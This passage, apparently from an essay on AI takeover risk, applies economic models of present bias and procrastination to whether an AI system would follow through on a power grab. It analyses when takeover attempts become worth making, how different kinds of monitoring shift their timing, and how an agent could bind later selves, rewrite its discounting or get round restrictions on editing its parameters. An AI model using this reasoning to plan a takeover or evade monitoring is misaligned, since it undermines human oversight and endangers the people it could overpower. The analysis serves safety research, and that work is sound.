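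Exponential waste therefore requires both a long plan and an agent that passes up a long series of chances to finish.

### Deadlines

Kleinberg and Oren illustrate the effect of deadlines with a student who must complete two small projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and she has β = 1/2, so she counts the current week's effort double.

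In the first week, her best plan is to do nothing now and one project in each of the other weeks, which feels like 2 × 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, but leaving both to the last week feels like 2 × 1 + 9 = 11, so she puts off the first project. In the last week, doing both feels like 2 × 9 = 18, which is more than the course is worth to her, and she drops out.

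The instructor can prevent this by making the first project due by the end of the second week. The student can no longer choose the plan that felt like 11, so she accepts the one that feels like 12. In the last week the remaining project feels like only 8, so she does it and passes. Removing an option could never help a time-consistent student, because she would have followed the best plan anyway.

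Deadlines seem to work less well on people than in the example. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a lengthy task. In the model, though, a single final deadline has a clear effect on a one-step task. In the last period, the agent can no longer wait, so its only choices are again to act or quit, and it acts if R is at least bc.

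### Putting off a power grab

O'Donoghue and Rabin had tasks such as writing a dissertation in mind, so applying their results to an AI system that wants power is an extrapolation. Suppose such a system is naive and present-biased, and its plan includes a step with a large immediate drawback, such as giving up useful work, using scarce resources or doing something it finds objectionable. If it loses little by waiting another day, it may never take that step.

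The argument about power grabs would then reach its conclusion without its second premise, because a procrastinating agent never prefers giving up to carrying on. It fails to complete the plan even though it always wants and expects to.

Delay can also stop an agent whose motive is far too strong for it to abandon the plan. On a chain, an agent with β = 1/2 always finishes if the payoff is at least twice the total cost. But if it can wait, and the opportunity has a 1% chance of closing each period, it can keep putting off a single step unless the payoff is at least about a hundred times the cost of that step.

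Saklakov's takeover model shows how much the option to wait can matter. The next table gives the largest one-time loss his agent would accept to take over, as a multiple of its reward r per step. It compares an agent that must decide now or never with a naive agent that can also wait.

| β | Now or never | Able to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 49r | 49r |
| 0.9 | 44r | 7r |
| 0.5 | 24r | none |

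An agent with β = 0.5 would keep postponing even a takeover that involved no loss. Acting now instead of one step later brings benefits worth about 2r, through reduced risk and earlier rewards. The agent halves that value because the benefits lie in the future, which leaves slightly less than the r it can earn immediately by waiting. Even a mild bias of β = 0.9, which hardly matters when the choice is now or never, reduces the loss the agent would accept by more than four fifths.

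The strength of this effect depends on the agent's circumstances. An agent with steady rewards and no reason to expect replacement gives up a lot by acting today and loses little by waiting until tomorrow. It loses more by waiting if another system or a group of people might take the resources first, if its developer might replace it with a newer model, or if someone might discover its preparations. If the expected loss from waiting grows large enough, the agent will act.

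Whether the agent keeps delaying also depends on the kind of benefit it wants from power. If power would benefit it every day, each day of delay loses a day of that benefit, and an agent that valued the benefit highly enough would start at once. If the agent cares only about who is in control at the end of the century, it loses almost nothing by waiting another day.

Some safety measures could therefore have mixed effects. Monitoring that catches an agent only when it makes its attempt lowers the expected payoff of the attempt but doesn't penalize waiting. Monitoring that may expose the agent's plan at any time, even while it is idle, also gives it a reason to act sooner. This doesn't justify leaving an AI system unmonitored so that it keeps waiting, because a time-consistent agent would take advantage of the lack of monitoring without procrastinating.

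### How easily the delay could end

An agent that has been putting off a power grab still wants power, and it may have finished all the easier preparations. A small change in its situation could then be enough to make it carry out the power grab.

One such change is a fixed retirement date. Under a steady 1% risk of replacement in each period, the earlier agent with β = 0.5 and a payoff of 50c delays until the opportunity closes. If it learns that its developer will switch it off on a certain day, it will delay until the last moment and then act, because at that point it needs a payoff of only about 2c.

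The step might also become easier. Akerlof sent the box because his friend's shipment made it easy, not because he had overcome his reluctance to post it. Suppose a step takes 10 units of effort on most days but 4 on one day in a hundred, each day's delay is as bad as 0.1 units of effort, and b = 2. On an ordinary day, acting feels like 20 and acting tomorrow feels like about 10, so the agent waits. On an easy day, acting feels like 8, so it acts. It has a 63% chance of meeting an easy day within a hundred days and a 97% chance within a year. People overseeing the agent might see months of harmless behaviour and have no warning of the day on which the step becomes easy.

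An agent might also find a way to split the hard step into smaller ones. Akerlof's rule applies to each stage separately, so if the step is split into ten equal parts, a tenth of the loss from delay is enough to keep the agent from putting them off. An agent that foresees its own delays has a further reason to look for a way to split the step.

Finally, an assistant that put off every tedious part of a project until the next day would be of little use, so its developers would try to train the habit out of it or set it frequent deadlines. Either remedy could also help the agent follow through on a plan to gain power. Training might remove the bias altogether, and an agent used to deadlines might start setting them for its own plans.

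## What changes when the agent foresees its own changes of mind

A naive planner can put off a step forever. A sophisticated planner has the same bias but foresees its effects, so it plans around its later choices. Economists model such an agent as a series of selves, one for each period. Each self controls only its own period's choice but also cares about later periods, which it weighs differently from the selves that will choose then.

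### Planning backwards

The sophisticated planner finds its plan by *backward induction*. It first works out what its future self would do at the last choice it could face. It then moves back one choice and works out what the self there would do, given what would follow if that self waited. It repeats this step until it reaches the present.

Lattimore and Hutter give a short example. At step 1, an agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and receive another 3 at step 3. The agent's first self multiplies rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. It values stopping immediately at 4 × 2 = 8 and continuing to the end at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, so it would prefer to continue to the end.

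The second self multiplies step 2 by 3 and step 3 by 1. It values taking the 3 at 9 and continuing at 3 + 3 = 6, so it will take the 3. By the first self's weights, that outcome is worth 2 + 3 = 5. A naive planner continues past step 1 expecting 9 and gets 5. A sophisticated planner foresees that its second self will take the 3, so it settles for the 8.

### Four Saturdays

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses two examples to show that foresight can help or hurt. In one, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so she would lose 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility, depending on which one she misses. The report brings the same later benefit whenever she writes it. She has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so she counts a loss today in full and halves any later loss.

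| Saturday | Cost of writing today | What waiting seems to cost a naive planner | What waiting seems to cost a sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (write on Saturday 2) | 2.5 (write on Saturday 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (write on Saturday 3) | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) |
| 4 | 13 | cannot wait | cannot wait |

A time-consistent person writes the report on Saturday 1. The naive planner prefers to wait every week and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated planner works backwards from Saturday 4. She sees that she would wait on Saturday 3, so waiting on Saturday 2 would mean missing the best film, a loss of 13. She will therefore write the report on Saturday 2, so she can safely put it off on Saturday 1.

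In the other example, the person has a coupon for one film. The same numbers are now rewards, which she enjoys immediately.

| Saturday | Value of going today | What waiting seems worth to a naive planner | What waiting seems worth to a sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | 2.5 (go on Saturday 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | 4 (go on Saturday 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) | 6.5 (go on Saturday 4) |
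| 4 | 13 | cannot wait | cannot wait |

A time-consistent person waits for the best film, worth 13, on Saturday 4. The naive planner intends to do the same but gives in on Saturday 3, when a film worth 8 today beats half of 13. The sophisticated planner foresees that she would give in on Saturday 3, so she would take the film worth 5 on Saturday 2 rather than wait for the 8. Because she foresees that too, she goes on Saturday 1 and sees the worst film, worth 3.

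O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks like these, a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive planner with the same bias. The naive planner expects that waiting will lead to the best remaining date, while the sophisticated planner knows it may lead to a worse one, so waiting never looks better to the sophisticated planner than to the naive one. Acting earlier helps when the burden of acting is immediate and can hurt when the reward is immediate. Even a very mild bias can add up to a severe loss, through repeated delay for naive planners and through this kind of unravelling for sophisticated planners.

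### Fewer failed attempts and shorter delays

A sophisticated planner never starts a plan that it will not finish. In the earlier plan with steps of 1 and 4, it doesn't take the first step, whereas a naive planner takes that step and then quits. In the gym example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated person with the same present bias but no sunk-cost bias doesn't buy the membership. She also turns down a more expensive membership that would lower the cost of the class from 12 to 10, because that cost would still feel like 20, which is more than the benefit of 19.

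When a plan is a single chain of steps, a sophisticated planner, which foresees its own changes of mind, completes exactly the same power grabs as a planner that doesn't. Either one reaches the end only if the payoff is at least as large as the highest cost of finishing that it will perceive along the way. The sophisticated planner skips the attempts that would have failed, which might otherwise have alerted people to its intentions.

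When an agent has several routes or can wait, foresight also keeps its cost within b times the lowest possible, whereas a naive planner's cost can grow exponentially. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* proves the bound by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the bound holds for every state the agent could move to next. The first step of the cheapest route feels like b times its true cost, and everything after it will cost at most b times the lowest possible from there, so taking that step feels like at most b times the cost of the whole route. The agent chooses the option that feels cheapest, and no option costs more than it feels, so the agent's actual cost is also at most b times the lowest possible.

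A related theorem shows that in any task with a finite number of steps, a payoff of b times the lowest cost is enough to get a sophisticated planner to the goal. A sophisticated planner with β = 1/2 will therefore complete a power grab worth at least twice its lowest cost, even if it has many opportunities to delay.

The agent will also act fairly soon in the case in which the naive planner failed, where β = 0.5, the opportunity has a 1% chance of closing in each period, and the payoff is 50 times the cost of one step. If that cost is 1, acting now is worth −1 + 0.495 × 50 = 23.75. Acting k periods later is worth 24.25 × 0.99ᵏ, which is 24.01 after one period, 23.77 after two and 23.53 after three. The agent therefore prefers waiting one or two periods to acting now, but not waiting three. If it expects to act in every third period, each self will do what the earlier selves expected, so the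 agent delays by at most two periods. With a payoff of 10 instead of 50, the same reasoning allows a delay of up to 11 periods.

Procrastination was the most powerful obstacle that time inconsistency placed in the way of a strongly motivated agent. Foresight removes most of it.

Foresight does not always save effort, though. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* describes a task in which it nearly doubles the effort spent by an agent with b = 2. For example, one route might take 100 units of effort now and 1 unit later, but the agent will be tempted to replace that last unit with 1.9 units a little later still. Another route takes nothing now and 201.8 units later. The naive planner compares 2 × 100 + 1 = 201 with 201.8, takes the first route, gives in to the temptation and spends 101.9 units in all. The sophisticated planner foresees the temptation, so it compares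 2 × 100 + 1.9 = 201.9 with 201.8, takes the second route and spends almost twice as much effort as the naive planner, even though giving in would have added only 0.9 units.

### When a larger prize puts the agent off

Raising the payoff can make a sophisticated planner less willing to act. Suppose that b = 2 and a plan takes 3 units of preparation. The agent can then finish immediately with 3 more units, or wait one period, using none, and finish with 5.

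| Payoff | What the last self would do | What the middle self would do | Perceived cost at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Refuse, since 5 feels like 10 | Finish immediately | 6 + 3 = 9 | Starts and finishes |
| 10 | Finish | Wait, since 5 later beats 3 now, which feels like 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Never starts |
| 11 | Finish | Wait | 6 + 5 = 11 | Starts and finishes late |

With a payoff of 9, the middle self has to finish immediately because the last self would refuse. A payoff of 10 makes the last self willing, so the middle self leaves the work to it. That makes the plan too much work for the first self. The paper constructs larger tasks in which the payoffs that attract the agent form exponentially many separate ranges.

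So if a foresighted AI system ignores a small opportunity for power, we can't assume it would have ignored a smaller one. But these reversals occur only among fairly marginal plans. In the example, the lowest possible cost is 6, so any payoff of 12 or more is enough.

### Acting too soon

A sophisticated planner may act before the best moment because it doesn't trust itself to act when that moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a student who must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, when she has the whole day. Writing makes her miss televised sport that is worth 3, 8 and 13 to her on the three days. By her long-run weights, the net values are 9, 10 and 5, so a time-consistent student would write on Saturday.

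With β = 1/2, writing the paper on Saturday will feel worth 9 − 8 = 1 when Saturday comes, while leaving it until Sunday will feel worth half of 5, or 2.5. On Friday, the student foresees that if she waits until Saturday, she will delay again until Sunday. Writing on Friday feels worth 6 − 3 = 3, which is more than 2.5, so she writes the paper that night, whereas a naive student writes it on Sunday.

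An AI system seeking power could be in a similar position. Waiting might let it gather more resources, but the decisive step might also become harder as people improved their security. If the system predicted that it would keep delaying past the best moment, it might make a weaker attempt early. The student loses little, getting 9 instead of 10, but the loss can be much larger when success brings an immediate reward.

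Suppose a system's chance of seizing power is 1% today and grows by a factor of 1.09 each month, reaching 74% after 50 months and staying there. For simplicity, assume that the whole benefit arrives the moment an attempt succeeds and that failure costs nothing. A time-consistent agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future waits all 50 months. A present-biased agent with b = 1.1 prefers an attempt now to one next month, because 1.1 is more than 1.09, but it would wait two months for a chance 1.19 times as large. If it is naive, it waits until month 49, when its chance is 68%. If it is sophisticated, it foresees that it will make the attempt at month 49 rather than wait for month 50. At month 48 it would therefore be choosing between an attempt then and one a month later, and it would choose not to wait. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so it makes its attempt today, with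 a 1% chance of success.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* proves that in tasks where the agent only collects rewards, a sophisticated planner may get an exponentially small share of what is available, while a naive planner always gets at least 1/b of it. The naive planner has this guarantee because each step reduces the best total it can still collect by at most b times the reward it collects on that step. These reductions add up to the best total at the start, so that total is at most b times what the naive planner collects.

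An attempt with a 1% chance of succeeding is better for the people such a system might overpower than one with a 74% chance. But the 1% attempt would leave them less time to prepare, and a system that survived a failed attempt might try again.

The assumption that success pays off immediately matters a great deal here. Most of the value of lasting control would come later, and a present-biased agent discounts later benefits by β whether it acts today or next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that if neither the cost nor the reward of acting is immediate, the agent behaves as a time-consistent one would. Suppose instead that a share s of the benefit comes at once. The agent then prefers acting now to acting next period only if waiting one period improves its prospects by a factor below

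1 + s(b − 1).

When s = 1, this factor is b, as in the example. If control would benefit the agent equally in each of a thousand periods, s is 0.001, and an agent with b = 2 refuses to wait only if its prospects are improving by less than 0.1% per period. So an agent that wants lasting control is much less prone to unravelling than one that wants something it can enjoy as soon as it succeeds, such as an end to work it dislikes.

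The unravelling may also fail when a plan has more than one tempting step. Suppose a person with β = 1/2 can collect rewards of 6, 11 and 21 in three periods. If she may take only one and is sophisticated, she takes the 6. If she must take two, she knows that taking the 6 now would lead her to take the 11 next, which makes the pair worth 6 + 5.5 = 11.5 to her today. If she waits, she will have to take the 11 and the 21, which are together worth 16 to her today. So she waits and collects 32, while a naive person takes the 6 and the 11. A power grab with several stages could likewise make a foresighted agent more patient.

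Real agents also face more uncertainty than these examples allow. In some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who are slightly unsure of each other's type can cooperate for most of the game, whereas if they were certain, cooperation would unravel from the last round. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that uncertainty might similarly slow the unravelling among an agent's selves. But they see two problems with the comparison. The agent would still give in during a final stretch, and each self would have to treat the patience of earlier selves as evidence about later ones, which makes sense only if the agent doesn't know its own β.

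### More than one stable plan

Backward induction starts from the last choice, but some plans have no fixed end. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a sophisticated agent still has a plan that none of its selves would want to depart from, provided the others keep to it. Game theorists call such a plan a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. Lattimore and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the expected value of very distant rewards shrinks to nothing. They cut off all rewards after some date, solve that shorter problem backwards, and repeat this with later and later dates. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a plan for the problem with no end.

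There may be several such plans. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent with the two-step window, which never collected its growing reward (1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on). If that agent is sophisticated, exactly two plans are stable:

- Collect at any odd-numbered step and wait at any even-numbered one. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1.
- Collect at any even-numbered step and wait at any odd-numbered one. The agent gets 2/3 at step 2.

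Under either plan, a self that expects the next self to collect will wait for the larger reward. A self that expects the next self to wait will collect, because any later reward lies beyond the two steps it cares about. The first self would choose the second plan, since it prefers 2/3 to 1/2.

But the second self could reason in the same way and switch to the odd-numbered plan, which would let it wait for the 3/4 at step 3. If every self does this, the agent never collects, even though each self correctly understands its bias. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes the same problem in an agent with present bias that believes in one equilibrium in even periods and another in odd periods. Economists usually rule out such switching by assuming that the agent's expectations about any given date stay the same over time.

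An AI agent may not satisfy that assumption. If it replans from scratch at every step, it might settle on a different equilibrium each time and so procrastinate despite its foresight. A written record of the plan could help its later selves coordinate. Lattimore and Hutter say that researchers can say surprisingly little about how such selves would choose among equilibria, and they take this as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

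### Slightly wrong predictions

Many agents are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. A *partially naive* planner knows that it will be biased but underestimates by how much. Sarver works out what such a planner would do about the report that takes 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of effort. Sarver keeps the true β at 1/2 and varies only the β that the agent expects its later selves to have.

| β the agent expects | Saturday on which it acts | Cost |
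|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to just under 0.615 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.615 to just under 0.625 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 4 | 13 |

An agent that expects 0.63 is much closer to the truth than one that expects 1, yet it does no better. An agent whose expectation falls in the narrow middle range mistakenly thinks it would put off the report from Saturday 2 to Saturday 3. A loss of 8 on Saturday 3 feels like 4, which is worse than losing 3 today, so it acts on the first Saturday and does better than the fully sophisticated planner.

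For any particular task, Sarver shows that a small enough error about β makes no difference. But for any error that makes the agent too optimistic, however small, there is some task on which it will lose heavily. Suppose that b = 2, the agent believes that its later selves will have b = 1.8, and the cost of a step starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each period. Acting now feels like a cost of 2 and acting next period feels like 1.9, so the agent delays. It predicts that it will act next period, because acting then would feel like 1.8 × 1.9 = 3.42, which is less than the 3.61 for delaying further. But when next period arrives, acting feels like 3.8, so it delays again. If it cannot quit, the step costs it more than 600 after ten periods.

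*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* finds that an agent that underestimates its bias can suffer exponential losses, just as a naive one can. If the agent overestimates its bias and believes its factor to be b′, its cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible. Slightly overestimating the bias is therefore much safer for the agent than slightly underestimating it.

### Which kind of planner would an AI system be?

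An agent's predictions can be fully correct only if it knows exactly how it will weigh the future at every later step. According to Lattimore and Hutter, an agent needs this knowledge to follow an equilibrium plan. Current language models cannot yet reliably predict even simpler facts about themselves.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models before each coding task how likely they were to succeed. Every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were not generally better, although successive Claude versions improved. On longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten models estimated their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

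This resembles a naive planner's belief that it will finish, but it concerns ability. An agent could overestimate its skill at a task and still know whether it will want to carry on. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, which is more directly relevant because an agent of this kind would probably take a change of mind into account if it foresaw one.

Experience helped some models more than others. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and the tasks were chosen so that it could do half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon learned to accept about half of the contracts, though its stated confidence fell much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger ones have appeared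 since.

Small models can be little better than guessing when they predict, at the start of a task, whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two untrained Qwen2.5 agents on simulated household tasks, of which they completed 20% and 37%. Their confidence at the first step was higher in a successful run than in a failed one 56% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

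More generally, models predict their own behaviour better than chance. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compared models' reports about themselves, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, with what they then did. Even frontier models made mistakes on simple cases, but training improved their predictions, including on tasks outside the training set.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts its own behavior well is introspecting or using general knowledge of how similar models behave. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that models predict their own behavior better than they predict other models' behavior, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. The source of the prediction doesn't matter for planning, because a sophisticated planner only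 needs to predict its later choices correctly.

None of these studies asked whether a model can foresee a change in how it weighs the future, but researchers could adapt a test from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). A model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without working through it, the probabilities it will give to two actions after reasoning step by step. The model then does the reasoning, and the researchers compare its prediction with the result. Similarly, a researcher running the thirty-day project proposed earlier as a test for reversals could ask the agent on day 1 what it expects to choose on day 20. If the agent then switched to the sooner reward, the researcher could tell from its prediction whether it had been naive.

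A capable agent with a good memory seems likely to become at least partly sophisticated. It could see from its records how often it had planned to act tomorrow and then failed to, and an agent that can predict what people will do should be able to apply some of that skill to itself. But O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that people can know they are always too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. An AI system that learned its habits from human writing might share this blind spot. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* cites evidence suggesting that most people know they are biased but underestimate by how much.

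Foresight would also make an agent's inconsistency harder to detect. A naive agent leaves abandoned plans that its developers can find. A sophisticated agent either declines a plan at the outset or completes it, so developers who looked only for abandoned plans might conclude that it was time-consistent. An agent that knows its later selves will spoil a plan it cares about also has a reason to try to stop them.

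## Binding later selves: commitment, self-modification and resolve

A sophisticated planner that expects to drop a plan can try to keep itself from doing so. This is the main objection to the argument that time inconsistency would stop a power grab. The agent could make giving up impossible, attach a penalty to it, or change how its later selves weigh the future, and then the argument's second premise would fail. It could also carry on despite preferring to stop, which would contradict the third premise, that a later self gives up whenever it ranks carrying on below giving up.

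### Paying to lose an option

Strotz began his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He described two kinds of precommitment: making a later choice irrevocable, and arranging a penalty for departing from the plan. People pay to make both kinds of commitment. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he earned less interest that way.

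In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) distinguished this behaviour from ordinary changes of taste. Someone who expects to want a film tonight will normally book a hotel room with a television, because he wants his later wishes to prevail. Someone who is trying to give up late films asks for a room without one, and Schelling said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Normally, a person acts as if a fair-minded manager were looking after all his successive selves, but in the second case there is no such manager, and whichever self is in command tries to control what the others do.

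A naive planner would never give up anything to commit itself, because it is sure that it will keep to its plan. A sophisticated hyperbolic planner knows better. On Monday, it values 30 on Wednesday at 10 and 16 on Tuesday at 8, so it prefers to wait for the 30, but it expects to take the 16 when Tuesday comes. It will therefore give up as much as 2 on Monday to make sure that it waits. If it can give up part of the 30 on Wednesday instead, it will give up as much as 6, because the remaining 24 is worth 24 × 1/3 = 8 on Monday, the same as the 16.

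A penalty can require the agent to give up much less. On Tuesday the agent values the 16 at only 1 more than the alternative, which it values at 15, so a fine of slightly more than 1 for taking the 16 is enough to deter it. If the fine works, the agent never pays it.

The same method can make a back-loaded plan workable. In the earlier example, nine steps cost 1 each, the last step costs 20 and the payoff is 35. A sophisticated planner with β = 1/2 counts immediate costs double, so it foresees that the last step will feel like 40 and doesn't start. It would finish if quitting carried a later penalty of at least 5 or an immediate one of at least 2.5. At the start, the whole plan feels like a cost of 30, which leaves a surplus of 5, so the agent will accept an immediate cost of up to 2.5 to set up the penalty.

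Precommitment also works against delay. If an agent can bind itself today to take a step tomorrow, it discounts both the cost c and the later payoff R by β, so it agrees whenever R is greater than c. Strotz noticed that the US Army used to offer volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the security of army life, but not right away.

An agent that underestimates its bias may commit itself too weakly. Suppose the agent facing the step of 20 has b = 2 but believes that its later selves will have b = 1.8. It predicts that the last step will feel like 36, so it thinks a later penalty of 2 will be enough, because the payoff and penalty together come to 37. But when it gets there, the step feels like 40, so it quits after putting 9 into the earlier steps and then incurs the penalty as well.

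Strotz was more puzzled by how rarely people precommit than by the fact that they do it at all. His explanation was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will pay to keep options as well as to remove them. Suppose there is a chance p that Wednesday's 30 will fall through, and the agent will find out on Tuesday. If it has irrevocably given up the 16, its prospects on Monday are worth 10 × (1 − p), which is more than the 16's Monday value of 8 only if p is below 20%. With a fine of 1, the agent can still take the 16 if the later payment fails, and the remaining 15 is worth 7.5 on Monday. The fine is then worthwhile if p is below 80%. An agent planning something as unpredictable as a power grab would have good reason to prefer penalties to irrevocable commitments.

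### Removing a few options

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* studies commitment devices for agents that collect rewards. In such tasks, foreseeing its own later choices can leave an agent much worse off. In the earlier example, an agent with b = 1.1 foresaw that it would not wait from month 49 to month 50, when its chance of seizing power would reach 74%, so it tried at once, with a 1% chance of success.

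Applied to this example, each of the three devices in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* solves the problem:

- Pay now to raise a later reward. If success in month 50 brings 1% more than success at other times, the agent will wait in month 49. It will then wait in every earlier month too.
- Add a bypass, which is a direct route to a later stage. If the agent can switch itself off until month 50, it will do so today.
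- Delete an option. If the agent makes an attempt in month 49 impossible, it will choose in month 48 between a 63% chance at once, which feels like 69%, and a 74% chance two months later. It will wait, and so will all its earlier selves.

Removing one date out of 51 raises the agent's chance of success from 1% to 74%. The general guarantees are much weaker. In a task with n states, an agent that can add bypasses will collect at least 1/(bn) of the largest possible reward, which is one part in 2,000 when b = 2 and n = 1,000. For an agent that deletes options, and for any k above 2, there is a way to remove at most a fraction 2/k of the links between states that leaves the agent with at least n⁻ᵏ of the largest reward.

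To keep the removals to a tenth of the links, k has to be 20. With 1,000 states, the guaranteed share is then 10⁻⁶⁰, which is better than the worst case without removals (about 10⁻³⁰¹ when b = 2) but still too small to be of use to the agent. With 100 states, the guarantee is weaker than the worst case without removals. (The paper's introduction states a far stronger result than the theorem proves.) The example with one deleted date is therefore better evidence than the theorem of what commitment can do, though the example is a favourable case.

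Deleting options can also help when a plan requires effort. The sophisticated planner in an earlier example accepted a plan for a payoff of 9 or 11 but refused it for 10, because at 10 it foresaw that it would put off the second half of the work and make it harder. If it removes the option to wait, the plan feels like 9 units of effort at the start and 6 in the middle, so it starts and finishes for a payoff of 10. A computer can find the best set of deletions quickly. But if the plan is a single chain of steps, there are no other routes to delete, and only a restriction or penalty on quitting can keep the agent going.

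### Rewriting the discount function

A person who puts the alarm clock across the room still wants to stay in bed when it rings. An AI system might be able to remove the wish itself. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent with the weights 1/(1 + t) could change them to

1/(1 + t + m),

where t is the delay from now and m is the number of periods since the change. As each day passes, the delay to any given date falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight of that date stays the same.

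If the agent makes this change on Monday, the reversal disappears.

| When the agent judges | Weights of Tuesday and Wednesday | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (m = 0) | 1/2 and 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday, without the change | 1 and 1/2 | 16 | 15 |
| Tuesday, after the change (m = 1) | 1/2 and 1/3 | 8 | 10 |

The modified agent passes Lattimore and Hutter's test for consistency because each later list of weights is identical to the first. Like Moghimi and colleagues' corrected agent, it becomes more patient over time.

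A present-biased agent can do the same by giving full weight to the day of the change and β to every later date. From the next day on, it has no present bias. The agent in the first section that planned to accept a loss of 10 for a gain of 15 the next day, and then balked, would go through with it. But the change can't help with a hard step that the agent must take on the day of the change, because that day keeps its extra weight.

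Self-modification has an advantage over a penalty because a modified agent agrees with its earlier self and has no reason to undo the change, whereas an agent facing a penalty may look for a way to escape it. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, observed that a person's wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the other self's plans. A complete modification would prevent this by removing the wayward self.

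If the agent instead waits until Tuesday to modify itself, it will preserve Tuesday's weights and take the 16. Each self wants to make its own weights permanent, so the first self able to do so determines which weights the agent keeps.

### Does disagreement lead to modification?

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with time-inconsistent discounting would, almost by definition, want to modify itself. Its utility function, including its discounting, represents everything it wants. If it were content for a later self to divide resources differently, its utility function would already allow for that, and there would be no inconsistency. They think of later selves as other agents. An AI system might give itself a strong dislike of yielding to blackmail if potential blackmailers could see the change and would leave it alone. It might likewise change its discounting to improve how its later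 selves behave.

The argument shows that the agent would prefer its later selves to use its present weights if it could arrange this without giving anything up. To act on that preference, the agent must also foresee that its later selves will disagree with it, which a naive planner does not. It must know how to change their weights without damaging anything else, and it must judge the results by its present weights. An agent that judged each possible future by the utility function it would have in that future might prefer to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy.

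Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claimed that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. This drive would lead a capable time-inconsistent agent to make its discounting consistent. If the agent kept the formula 1/(1 + t), with t measured from each new day, the weights it gives to particular dates would change as time passed. To preserve its present weights for those dates, it has to change the formula. The reason for protecting a utility function is that an agent with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, which is a reason to preserve the weights rather than the formula.

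Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that want to change their utility functions. One example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) is a criminal system that accepts law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. The paper also suggests that a system will usually be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. A sophisticated planner with shifting weights lacks that certainty, which is why it would want to modify itself.

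### Why an agent might leave its discounting alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six theoretical reasons why an AI system might not make the change, or might not make it at first. They tested none of these reasons on a real system.

The simplest reason an agent might not change how it discounts the future is that it may be unable to. Its creators may have restricted its ability to change its utility function, perhaps to protect goals they believed were safe. This reason applies strongly to agents built on language models, which usually run on fixed parameters they cannot edit. Such a model also has no separate line of code for its discount function, so even with access to its parameters it would have to work out which ones to change. However, the restriction depends on the security around the parameters, and an agent that helped to train other models might find an indirect way round it.

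A system might also dislike modifying itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to a person who wants to marry someone very charitable but is bothered by how charitable people neglect their families. She might prefer to keep her annoyance, because losing it would change too much about her. The comparison fits conflicting goals better than discounting. Judged by the agent's present discount weights, locking in those weights can only improve what its later selves do, unless other people react to the change. Only a dislike of self-modification as such would count against it, and a dislike of fixed strength would prevent the change only if the agent had little to gain from it.

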